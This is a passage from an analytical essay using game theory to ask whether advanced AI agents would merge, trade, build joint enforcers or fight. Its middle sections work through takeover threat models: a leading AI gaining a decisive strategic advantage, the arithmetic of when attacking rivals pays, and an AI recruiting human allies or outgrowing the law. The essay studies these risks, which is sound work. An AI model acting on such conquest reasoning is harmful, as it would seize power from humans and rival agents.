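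Even agents with no secrets can face a commitment problem, and Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows how they might solve it without merging. The gunslingers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both would prefer peace but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gets a gunslinger 55 instead of 50 if the other keeps the peace, and 40 instead of 25 if the other attacks.

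In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes his simplest solution, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise betrays it. If one gunslinger submits CliqueBot, the other can get 50 by submitting the same program, but no more than 40 by submitting anything else. If both submit CliqueBot, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Each gets 50, as it would from a merger, but keeps its own goals.

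CliqueBot is fragile because it defects if the other program's text differs from its own by even one character. Later researchers designed programs that examine what the other program will do. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. Critch and colleagues showed that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first find a proof about the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that programs of this kind are a natural model for dealings between AI agents, which could be transparent to each other in a way that humans can't.

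A program can also simulate its opponent. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so Oesterheld's version has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, which eventually ends the chain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that a third player makes this much harder. Each simulation then starts nearly two new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

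According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its security level, the same range of outcomes as in the merger game. In theory, then, programs that can read each other can solve any commitment problem that merging can.

The practical record is weaker. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. Analyzing the code was so unreliable that the most successful programs ignored it. Cooperation may not require full transparency, however. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about their opponents and found that more information let the players sustain more cooperation. More information also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model in which successful programs spread.

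In these games, the gunslinger also knows that the program it reads controls all of its opponent's weapons. In the real world, an agent could show a peaceful program and keep a second one in reserve. Dai can reply that a jointly built successor is easier to inspect, but two agents that can build a successor together can also build something more modest.

### An enforcer with a narrow mandate

Two agents could jointly build a machine whose only task is to enforce their treaty. They would hand over their weapons and keep their other property and goals. If the enforcer cost 1 per period to run, A and B would save 9 of the 10 they spend on arms, and a full merger could save at most 1 more.

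*CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents based on language models, includes a small-scale version of this idea. Each agent proposes a contract or a mediator, and the agents choose among the proposals by approval voting, in which each may support several. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do in every situation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports that, in tests of this group of mechanisms, models that reason better betrayed each other more readily when they played only once. More intelligent agents therefore won't necessarily cooperate, and they may need an enforcer as much as less capable agents do.

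The gain also depends on who builds the enforcer and for what purpose. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a buyer and seller who can trade only through a broker that maximizes its own profit. With values between 0 and 1, the broker allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which halves the possible gain. If A and B design the enforcer themselves, it doesn't need a profit motive, provided they can verify that it has none.

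The more such an enforcer has to decide for itself, the more it resembles a merged agent, and it is hard to say exactly when it becomes a partial merger. A machine that returns a deposit when a stated condition holds is just part of a contract. But suppose A builds a giant laser to push its spacecraft, and the laser could also burn B's factories. If the treaty doesn't mention lasers, the enforcer must weigh the loss to A from banning the laser against the danger to B from allowing it. That requires deciding how much A's goals count relative to B's, which is what the weights in a merger express. Coase's employment contract similarly sets limits and leaves the employer to decide everything within them.

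It also matters whether A and B can take back the military power they gave the enforcer. If they can dismiss it by agreement, they are still two agents with a shared police force. Otherwise, they have permanently merged their military power and kept the rest separate.

By this standard, supporters of trade have a strong case against full mergers and a weaker case against partial mergers. When two agents arm only against each other, most of the saving comes from placing force under joint control, which they can do without combining their other goals. But even an enforcer with a narrow mandate must be able to defeat either party, so if its goals drift, both could lose everything, much as they could after a full merger. Coase makes a related point about governments, which he compares to a "super-firm" that can seize property and faces no competitors.

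### Deals over power itself

The case for trade is weakest when the thing in dispute also determines who would win a war. Suppose A and B each hold half of a territory worth 100, but A has grown stronger and now has a 70% chance of winning a war for all of it. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, so A expects 60 from war and B expects 20. A will therefore no longer accept 50. Both would prefer any lasting division that gives A between 60 and 80 to war, and B could apparently keep the peace by giving up land worth 10.

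Now suppose that this land contains the only mountain pass between them, and that holding it would raise A's chance of victory to 95%. Once A has the pass, it expects 95 − 10 = 85 from war and won't settle for less, which leaves B with 15 at most. B can foresee this, so if A's second demand would follow quickly, B does better to fight now for an expected 20. A would gladly promise to stop at 60, but it would gain by breaking the promise once it held the pass.

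A court that enforced the first division would solve the problem, but A and B are in this position because they have no court. Trade in ordinary goods is safer because buying wheat seldom gives the buyer the power to seize the seller's farm. Barnett's paperclip maximizer could pose the same problem on a larger scale. If it spends its wages on factories and computing power, it could eventually become strong enough to ignore the law, even if every purchase was legal.

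A merger removes the difficulty if the handover is safe, because no separate A remains to make a second demand. But agreeing on the weights may take a long time. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that agreements are easier to enforce but harder to reach when states expect to deal with each other far into the future. The threat of lost cooperation deters cheating, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will live with them for longer. The terms of a merger are permanent, so this reason to hold out would be at its strongest, and the agents would have to keep paying for arms until they agreed.

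If A and B can separate the source of power from the rest of the prize, they can use a narrow enforcer and give up less than they would in a full merger. The enforcer could hold the pass, and A could take its extra 10 in farmland. But the more of the prize that is also a source of power, the more the enforcer must hold. If A and B are competing for energy and computing power, which are useful for fighting and for almost any other goal, the enforcer might have to control nearly everything they own, and the arrangement would then differ little from a full merger.

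## The case that conquest comes before any merger

Treaties, enforcers and mergers all require at least two agents that can bargain. But the first agent to become powerful enough might disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. The number of agents that survive would then depend on timing and force, and hardly at all on how much they would have gained by merging.

This view owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that its security depends on. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*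 (2023) requires, more specifically, that the leader have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but conquest is only one of the routes he describes. A democratic world republic would also be a singleton, as would a world in which everyone came to share the same goals. Two agents that merged and had no other rivals would form one too. Conquest and merger can therefore both leave a single agent in charge, but a conqueror serves only its own goals.

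### Past cases of an overwhelming lead

In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a post by KatjaGrace (2014), readers of Bostrom's book looked for historical examples. One suggested the Spanish conquests in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men twice defeated empires of millions. Others objected that disease accounted for much of the Spanish success and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. A later reader replied that an AI could recruit human allies in the same way. Those rebels had joined the stronger side with no way to hold it to its promises, and they apparently expected, wrongly, to keep a favored position after the victory.

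The American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 is a more doubtful case. One reader thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would probably not have crippled it.

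The United States proposed international control of atomic energy instead. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognized that the Western side could easily outvote him. The weaker party thus rejected a joint arrangement because it would have had too little say in it. Bostrom argues that many of the constraints that keep humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to an artificial system. For example, most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI designed to maximize paperclips, with each new one worth as much as the last, would take that bet at any odds better than even.

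### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a 2023 draft called *The Polarity Problem*, replace the loose idea of a lead with four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- Lag time is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
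- Attack time is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defense.

In the simplest version, the leader attacks as soon as it can and the laggard defends as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables an agent that has not finished its defense, and it always fails against one that has. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff:

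Leader's attack is complete after: takeoff time + attack time

Laggard's defense is complete after: lag time + takeoff time + defense time

The leader wins if its attack comes first. Takeoff time appears in both sums, so it cancels, and the condition for a single survivor is

attack time < lag time + defense time

If both takeoffs last ten years instead of one month, both dates get later by the same amount and the same side wins. This holds only if the two takeoffs are equally long. If the laggard's takeoff were ten days shorter than the leader's, the effect would be the same as cutting the lag by ten days.

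Bostrom thinks the shape of the takeoff matters too. Suppose an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and then only three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would have a strongly superintelligent AI three months before its rival's AI began driving most of its own improvement, so the gap in ability would be enormous. This gap makes no difference in the simple model, because a finished defense holds however capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape could matter if the chance of victory depended on relative capability. That assumption seems more realistic, and it favors the leader.

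### From a lag of months to a lag of days

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to the six possible orders of lag, attack and defense times. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defense to take days, with defense taking about half as long as attack.

| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
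| Lag, attack, defense | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defense, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defense, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defense, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defense | 0.04 | Depends |
| Attack, defense, lag | 0.04 | Depends |

The leader is certain to win whenever the lag alone, or the defense time alone, is longer than the attack time. The first four rows therefore give a probability of at least 0.92 that only one agent survives. The probability may be higher because the leader can also win in the last two rows, for example when the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and the defense takes 5. The probabilities illustrate the method and are not measurements.

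Now suppose the lag is 2 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 10. The laggard's defense is ready 12 days after the leader finishes its takeoff, 18 days before the attack, so both agents survive. The leader would need a lag of more than 20 days to win with these attack and defense times.

That threshold is the attack time minus the defense time, and it shrinks if the agents work faster. If both worked ten times as fast, an attack would take 3 days and a defense 1, so a lag of 2 days would produce a tie. With the same lag, the leader would win at any higher speed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same arithmetic to argue for limiting AIs' resources, since slowing the agents raises the threshold. With an attack time of 100, a defense time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader just wins. If scarcity makes attack and defense take 50% longer and the lag stays the same, the laggard is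 ready after 126, before the attack finishes at 150.

There is a provisional case that the leader has the advantage. In computer security, if the attacker and the defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's system, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack will succeed. This balance may change as both sides invest more, a question that needs separate treatment. The gaps between projects should be small in a field with many competitors, though unpredictable jumps in ability could open large ones.

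*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a smaller lead. Progress may be continuous enough that no single step gives an agent a decisive advantage over rivals one step behind. Rivals backed by a state may also be able to steal the leader's AI, and current security cannot prevent this. In the model's terms, theft shortens the lag, although the thief still needs the skill and the computers to use what it stole. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also thinks several powerful agents are more likely than one, partly because the gaps between competitors are narrow.

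In the simple model, even if both agents survive, they have little reason to merge, because a finished defense protects its owner permanently. In reality, they might have to keep spending resources to renew their defenses, and models of arming are better suited to estimating how much.

### When the agents can choose

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let each agent act on its own estimates and preferences. The leader attacks if

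p × value of victory + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of not attacking

where p is the probability it assigns to victory. Suppose it values victory at 100 and leaving the laggard alone at 60. If a failed attack is worth 50, it attacks when p is above 20%. If a failed attack is worth 0, because the laggard retaliates or other agents stop trading with it, p must be above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The laggard will defend even when a defense will probably come too late, because wasting some resources is much better than being destroyed.

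Letting either agent attack or defend changes little. The laggard could win only if the lag plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defense time, and it risks being attacked while it prepares. The leader could defend, but in the argument's ranking of outcomes, a failed attack is about as good for the leader as a successful defense, so it has little to lose by attacking.

Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. Suppose an agent knows that the gap is six months but gives itself only an even chance of being the leader. Its attack is less likely to succeed, and a rival is more likely to attack it first, so defense becomes more attractive.

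Additional agents have a similar effect, because the leader must defeat all of them before they can defend themselves. If the leader had an independent 92% chance of defeating each of five rivals, its chance of defeating all five would be 0.92⁵, or about 66%. Attacking several rivals would also divide its resources and slow each attack.

Even so, a world with more agents is not necessarily more peaceful. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) simulated conflicts between AI language models and found that wars were more common when there were more than two players. Of 65 such wars, 51 involved more than one attacker. When the players could communicate, there were 34 wars, and only 7 involved simultaneous attacks. These games are a rough guide to advanced agents, but they suggest that several agents could survive and still lose a great deal to fighting, which would increase the gains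 from merging.

### What a leader would accept

The assumption that matters most for merging is that bargaining cannot prevent the conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem. If the leader's chance of victory stays the same or grows, any concession it extracts from the laggard strengthens its reason to attack later. They allow exceptions where agents are built to keep their word, or where trade is valuable enough to make the leader honor a deal.

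In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies the same theory to a conflict between AI and humans. He expects information failures to be especially likely there because AI abilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Such failures might be less likely between two AIs that can inspect each other.

The commitment problem is a strong argument against a treaty between a leader and a laggard. A completed merger avoids that problem, but the leader must still prefer merging to war. A simple calculation shows when it would.

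Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs it c whether it wins or loses. It expects 100p − c from war. If merging itself costs nothing, the most it will leave the laggard is therefore

100 − (100p − c) = 100(1 − p) + c

A merger weighted by strength gives the laggard 100(1 − p), so the leader gains exactly c compared with war. Each share can be a part of the prize or, if the agents set the weights by lottery, a chance of getting all of it. The last column of the table adds a 2% risk that the successor is worthless to both agents.

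| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's cost of war | Leader expects from war | Most the laggard can get | Laggard's share by strength | Leader expects from merging by strength, with 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 58.8 |
| 80% | 10 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 78.4 |
| 92% | 5 | 87 | 13 | 8 | 90.2 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 2 | 1 | 97.0 |

The laggard's share falls as the leader becomes more likely to win, and the most it can demand falls further as the leader's losses from war shrink. In the first three rows, the leader still does better by merging, so even a 92% chance of victory doesn't make conquest the best choice if war would reduce the leader's payoff by 5% of the prize. In the last row, the leader prefers war. The laggard could not change that by giving up its whole share, because with a 2% risk of failure, a successor devoted entirely to the leader's goals would be worth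 98, no more than war.

Conquest is therefore most likely when the attacker is nearly certain to win and would lose almost nothing by attacking. A cyberattack on an agent with no defense might meet both conditions. In the simple Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader is either certain to win or certain to fail, so intermediate terms for a merger appear only when the outcome is uncertain.

The leader's attitude to risk also affects the terms. Suppose it has a 92% chance of winning, victory leaves it with 95, and defeat leaves it with nothing. If it values resources at their square root, war is worth 0.92 × √95, or about 8.97. A guaranteed share of about 80 is worth the same, so the laggard could get nearly 20 instead of 13. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building AIs with limits on how much they can value further success, which would similarly make conquest less appealing.

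### Why the date of the deal matters

Merging takes time, and the Lag-Attack-Defense model shows why that could be dangerous. With a lag of 90 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defense time of 3 days, the leader can win from day 6 after its takeoff ends until day 93, when the laggard's defense is ready. If a joint successor takes a year to build, the leader must either let that chance pass or insist that the laggard stop working on its defense, which would leave the laggard unprotected if the leader changed its mind.

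The side that falls behind would do better to have agreed on terms before anyone knew who would lead, because once one side has won, it no longer has any incentive to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could make a binding agreement that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

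Threats could also improve a laggard's terms while the leader is still vulnerable. In one scenario from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, a nuclear power fails to keep its superintelligence project secret, and the other nuclear powers threaten it until it joins a multinational project. The threats raise its cost of war, in the table's terms, enough to make sharing attractive. In another scenario, a state that already has a decisive advantage gives it up and lets all humans help shape the future. Nobody could force that state to share, so the outcome depends entirely on what it wants.

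An early agreement could also prevent an arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the hope of a decisive advantage could set off an intense one, and a merger afterward could not recover what the rivals had spent on it. But before the AIs exist, only the governments and companies building them can make a deal, and they cannot bind themselves by rewriting their own goals.

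## What armed peace costs, and when merging would save it

If two agents both survive the early stage, when one might have disabled the other, they may have to keep renewing their defenses for as long as both exist. Fearon's 2018 model of two states offers a way to estimate how much they would spend. In each period, both states decide how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter the other state and win their owner a better share of what the two dispute, but nobody can consume them, so the money is otherwise wasted.

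Both states would gain by agreeing to arm less, but if they cut too far, one of them would rather build up its forces and attack. How far they can cut depends on how much peace is worth to them, and spending on arms makes it worth less. A state that spends a fifth of its income on weapons has less to lose by risking a war that would end the need for them. Its rival therefore needs more arms to deter it, and paying for them makes war more tempting to the rival too.

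This differs from the usual account of the security dilemma, in which two states that only want to be safe arm because each is unsure what the other wants. In Fearon's model, each state can know exactly what the other wants and still have to pay for arms. So even two AIs that could read each other's goals might have to pay for them.

### The condition for peace

Fearon asked when arms can keep the peace and how much they cost. Bressler and colleagues, in a paper still in draft, extend his model to cases where no level of arms is enough. They use a contest success function that Fearon also suggested. If the attacker has forces a and the defender has forces d, then

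attacker's chance of winning = m × a / (m × a + d)

where m is the offense parameter. When the two forces are equal, the attacker wins half the time if m is 1 and three times out of four if m is 3. If m is 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance.

In this model, the loser of a war gets nothing from then on. The winner keeps its own income, takes all the disputed goods and the rival's assets, and never needs arms again, but it has to pay for the war. For convenience, the model spreads that cost evenly over all later periods.

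Peace can hold if there is some level of arms, x, that deters both sides. Each side must prefer spending x in every period to building the best invasion force it can afford and attacking a rival armed at x. The condition is simplest when both sides are very patient. An attacker will then put a whole period's income into the invasion, because one period hardly matters beside an endless future. If each side has an income of 1 per period, peace requires

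1 + g/2 − x ≥ [m / (m + x)] × (1 + g + v − c)

Here g is the total value of the disputed goods, which the two rivals share equally in peace, v is what a conquered rival is worth to the winner, and c is the cost of the war. All three are per period. The left side is what each rival gets from armed peace. The right side is the attacker's chance of winning multiplied by what the winner gets.

### A worked example

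Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the disputed goods are worth 0.2, a conquered rival is worth 0.5 and war costs 0.5. Without arms, peace would give each side 1.1. Winning a war gives 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.2. The least x that deters an attack therefore satisfies

(1.1 − x)(m + x) = 1.2m

If the two sides merged, they would have 2.2 between them and no need for arms against each other. The last column of the table shows how much better that is than what they would have separately.

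| Offense parameter (m) | Least arms that deter, as a share of income | Chance that an attack would succeed | Gross gain from merging, both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 91% | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 4% | 88% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 83% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 75% | 0.40 |
| Above about 0.61 | No level is enough | – | 1.00 |

As the third column shows, an attack on a side with just enough arms to deter it would probably succeed, because the attacker spends its whole income on the attack while its rival spends only a small part of its own on arms. The attacker is still deterred because victory is worth only slightly more than peace (1.2 against 1.1), so even a modest risk of losing everything makes an attack a bad bet. At m = 0.5, for example, the attack is worth 0.83 × 1.2 = 1.0, the same as armed peace.

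The same case shows Fearon's feedback. If arms spending didn't lower the value of peace, each side would need to spend only 4.5% of its income to deter the other. Spending that much lowers the value of peace from 1.1 to about 1.05, which raises the requirement to 6.9%. Meeting the new requirement lowers the value of peace again, so the requirement rises to 8.2%, then 8.9%. It eventually settles at 10% of income, and more than half of that comes from the feedback.

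When m is above about 0.61, the process never settles. Each increase in arms makes peace so much worse that it requires another, until arms would take up everything the two sides have. As m rises past 0.61, the outcome changes from a peace in which each side spends about 25% of its income on arms to war, and the gross gain from merging jumps from 0.49 to 1.00.

In this example, peace breaks down even though defense still has the advantage. At m = 0.7, an attacker needs about 1.4 times the defender's forces for an even chance of winning, and both sides would rather be attacked than attack. One of them attacks anyway because a peace that could hold would take too many resources. Bressler and colleagues call this situation "Rope-a-Dope", after Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting George Foreman tire himself out by punching.

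These figures are a low estimate of what merging could save on arms. Arms also help a side get more of the disputed goods, so each side is tempted to buy more than deterrence requires. Bressler and colleagues assume, as Fearon does, that the two sides cooperate enough to keep their arms at the lowest level that preserves peace. Rivals that didn't would spend more, so merging would save them more.

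### When the cost of war replaces arms

A slightly higher cost of war greatly reduces the arms that each side needs. If war costs 0.55 instead of 0.5, the arms needed fall from 10% of income to 4.5% at m = 0.5, and from 20% to 7% at m = 0.6. Peace can then hold up to m = 0.72.

At a cost of 0.6, even certain victory is worth only 1.1, no more than peace without arms. This is the ruinous war condition, which Bressler and colleagues call the Pyrrhic victory condition. For very patient sides, it holds when

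c ≥ g/2 + v

because the winner gains only the other half of the disputed goods and the conquered rival. Neither side then needs arms to deter the other, and m drops out of the calculation. Two agents in this position already have an unarmed peace, so merging would save them nothing on arms. This is the strongest support in the model for the view that deterrence can take the place of a merger, since it works even when attack is easy.

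Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have put much of the world in this position. If so, new cyberweapons or AI weapons that favor attack might not make war attractive. But nuclear weapons have this effect only if each side can still retaliate after a surprise attack. A weapon that could destroy the other side's arsenal before it could be used would both make attack easier and reduce the attacker's losses in a war.

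The model also takes the cost of war as given. But an agent that wants war to be ruinous usually has to build and protect the weapons that make it so, and this should be counted as arms spending. Bressler and colleagues add that rivals may attack a state while it is still trying to acquire such weapons.

They also claim that when the ruinous war condition holds, nobody would ever attack, whatever the offense–defense balance. That is true if the rival is peaceful, but not if a side expects to be attacked anyway. Suppose that m is 3, both sides have equal forces, and war costs 0.6. A side that waits to be attacked wins with probability 0.25, which is worth 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.275. If it attacks at the same moment as its rival, its chance of winning rises to 0.5, which is worth 0.55. Both results are much worse than peace, but attacking is still the better response to an expected attack. A false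 alarm could therefore start a war that neither side wanted.

The model leaves out accidents altogether, although Bressler and colleagues list accidental nuclear war among the reasons not to conclude that costlier wars are always better. A simple extension of the example suggests how much this matters. With a war cost of 0.6, two agents at peace have 2.2 per period between them, but only 1.1 after a war, which one of them has lost. If the chance of an accidental war is q per period and the interest rate is r, the share of the future's present value that falls after the war is about

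q / (q + r)

With a 0.1% risk per period and an interest rate of 5%, this share is about 2%, so the two agents lose roughly 0.02 per period to the risk, about as much as they lose to arms at m = 0.1 in the earlier table. If they discount the future at only 0.1% per period, the share is one half and the loss is 0.55. Deterrence can therefore replace merging with little loss among agents that care mostly about the near future. Agents that expect to last for millions of years need deterrence to be almost perfectly reliable, or the risk of accidents to keep falling.

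### Why the gain can fall when attack is very easy

A merged agent in this model would have permanent peace without arms, so the gross gain from merging equals the losses from anarchy, leaving aside any benefits unrelated to conflict. The main finding of Bressler and colleagues is that as attack gets easier, the two sides first become worse off and then better off. The gain from merging is therefore small where defense is strong, largest in the middle, and smaller again where attack is very easy, because conquest would soon unite the two sides anyway.

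The first half of the hump comes from the rising cost of deterrence. The second half depends on wars becoming less costly as attack gets easier. In the model, this could happen for two reasons.

One is that the size of an army matters less when attack is very easy. At m = 9, an attacker with equal forces already wins 90% of the time, so striking first matters much more than having a few extra troops. Extra arms make the most difference when neither attack nor defense has the advantage. If winning is worth W in total, each side in a war will spend

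W × m / (1 + m)²

on arms, up to the whole of its income. If winning is worth three times one period's income, each side spends 75% of that income at m = 1, 56% at m = 3 and 27% at m = 9. This saving matters only to sides that place some weight on the present. For very patient sides, W is so large that they spend everything they have in any war, which is a trivial loss to them because it lasts for one period.

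The other reason is that easy attack makes wars shorter. In the last version of the model, a war is a series of military operations, each of which costs k. An operation either decides the war or ends in stalemate, in which case another follows. Bressler and colleagues set the chance of stalemate at 1/(m + 1), so it is 1 in 11 when m is 10 and 10 in 11 when m is 0.1. The expected number of operations is 1 divided by the chance that an operation is decisive, and so

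expected cost of war = k / [1 − 1/(m + 1)] = k × (m + 1)/m

The draft inverts the fraction in this formula, printing k × m/(m + 1), and repeats the error in its ruinous war condition. At m = 0.1, a war lasts for 11 operations on average and should cost 11k, but the printed formula gives less than a tenth of k. The error doesn't undermine the argument, because the conclusions the draft states in words follow from the correct formula.

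The next table applies the corrected formula to the worked example, with k = 0.2. The two sides are again very patient, so any fall in the gain comes from shorter wars.

| Offense parameter (m) | Gain from merging if war always costs 0.5 | Cost of war if it varies with m | Gain from merging if the cost varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
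| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

If war has a fixed cost, the gain from merging rises as attack gets easier and then stays flat. Bressler and colleagues reach the same result for very patient sides, so easy attack does not by itself reduce the value of merging. If the cost varies, the gain follows a lopsided hump. Strong defense makes long wars so costly that neither side needs arms. Under strong offense, however, merging is still worth 0.72, far more than when arms could keep the peace.

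Most of what remains comes from the assumption that a conquered rival is worth only half as much to the winner as it was to itself. That lost value accounts for 0.5 of the gain in every case of war, and losses from the fighting account for the rest. The assumption seems reasonable for states, which often find that a conquered population resists. But an AI that wants raw materials might be able to use captured factories and energy just as well as its own, and then merging would prevent only the losses from fighting. Where attack was so easy that fighting caused almost no losses, merging would save very little.

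The figures combine both agents' results before anyone knows who will win. Even a war that destroys little in total can leave the loser with nothing, so the loser still has a strong reason to want to avoid it. The agents can only merge before the war, because only one of them will be left afterward. If their odds were even, they would split the small saving from merging, but as the previous section showed, a clear leader may not find its share worth the risks.

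### Why agents might fight to end an expensive peace

Bressler and colleagues argue that a sudden shift toward offense can make both sides better off if it replaces a costly armed peace with a short, decisive war. They compare this to the price wars that John D. Rockefeller fought in the 1870s, which cost him money at first but left him with fewer competitors. Their historical examples include the wars that unified China and Japan.

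The idea that states may fight because peace is too expensive goes back at least to Immanuel Kant in 1795. Bressler and colleagues also credit the political scientist Andrew Coe, who developed it in an unpublished manuscript called *Costly Peace*. The idea adds to Fearon's two explanations for war. Even if neither side misjudges the other's strength and neither is growing stronger, war can look better than peace because the winner can stop paying for arms.

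An earlier example shows how easily this can happen. Two agents share an income of 100 per period, each spends 5 per period on arms, and a war would cost each of them 10. At an interest rate of 5% per period, armed peace gives each agent 45 per period, which is worth 900 today. The winner of a war would need no arms and would keep the whole income, worth 2,000. An even chance of winning is therefore worth 1,000, or 990 after the cost of the war. Both agents would rather fight than pay for armed peace indefinitely. Armed peace would be the better choice only if a war cost each of them more than 100.

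When two sides must arm to protect a deal, the cost of those arms reduces Fearon's bargaining range, possibly to nothing. Merging restores the whole range, but so would any other arrangement that let both sides disarm safely, including an enforcer with a narrow mandate.

Suppose each side in the worked example could use a conquered rival's income as well as its own, so that v is 1 instead of 0.5, while the cost of war stays at 0.5. Victory is now worth 1.7. The arms needed for deterrence rise to 6% of income at m = 0.1 and 25% at m = 0.25. Just before peace breaks down, at m = 0.28, each side spends 41% of its income on arms and has 0.69 left, while a war with even odds would be worth 0.85 to each.

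Neither side starts that war, because an attacker at m = 0.28 would win only 41% of the time against a rival with that many arms. Both therefore remain in a peace that is worse for them than an even chance of winning everything. A merger with equal weights would give each of them 1.1, a joint gain of 0.82 per period. If m rises slightly further, war breaks out and the gain from merging falls to 0.5. The gain rises and then falls as m increases, much more clearly than in the first example, even though the cost of war is fixed.

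Armed peace is harder to keep when the parties are patient. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022), in *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes*, model two countries that must settle the same dispute in each of two periods. If only one period mattered, they would always prefer a settlement to a war, whatever arms they had. They may choose war when they also care about the next period, because winning now would spare the victor from arming again. Peace is more likely to last if they discount the future heavily. McBride and Skaperdas found the same pattern in an experiment, although models of repeated games often suggest that patience helps people cooperate. Very patient agents may therefore have more to gain from merging than states do.

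So far, arms have been a running cost, like soldiers' pay. Weapons that last for many periods lead to a different result. In Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, two equal states can each build one unit of arms per period, and the units never wear out. An attacker wins for certain if it has at least R times as many units as the defender, and loses otherwise. Both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. They stop at the smallest whole number above

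1 / (R − 1)

If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, each state builds one unit. If it needs 1.5 times as many, each builds three, and if it needs only 1.1 times as many, each builds eleven. As this ratio, R, approaches 1, the number of units each state builds grows without limit.

When the race does end, most of its cost has already been spent. Two agents that merged at that point would save only the cost of maintaining and replacing the weapons, which the model sets at zero. To save the rest, they would have to merge before the race began. The required stockpile also depends on how much one side can build before the other notices, so better monitoring reduces it. In a richer version of the model, where the chance of victory rises gradually with arms, the two states may also fight at the start because they expect the race to cost more than it is worth. Fearon finds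 this more likely when attack is easy and when the states place a high value on conquest.

### Trade can raise or lower spending on arms

The earlier case for trade was based on the assumption that agents have more reason to keep the peace when they benefit from trading with each other. This holds when the level of arms is fixed, but trade also affects how much each side arms.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe a 2001 model by Skaperdas and Syropoulos in which two identical small countries dispute a resource while trading with the rest of the world. At some world prices, trade leads them to spend so much more on arms that the extra spending outweighs their gains from trade. For example, an oil field on a disputed border is worth much more if the countries can sell its oil abroad at a high price than if they can only use it at home, so each may spend more on forces to win it.

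Trade between rivals usually improves the outcome, but the timing matters. In a later model that Garfinkel and Syropoulos summarize, two large countries compete for a resource and then trade, which typically leads them to arm less and leaves both better off. But in another of their models, countries trade now and may fight later, and the extra income from trade gives each a stronger incentive to arm.

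Their own 2022 model adds the choice between war and peace. Each country makes a different product, and both benefit from having the two products. War destroys part of the disputed resource and ends trade. The effect of trade then depends on how destructive war is:

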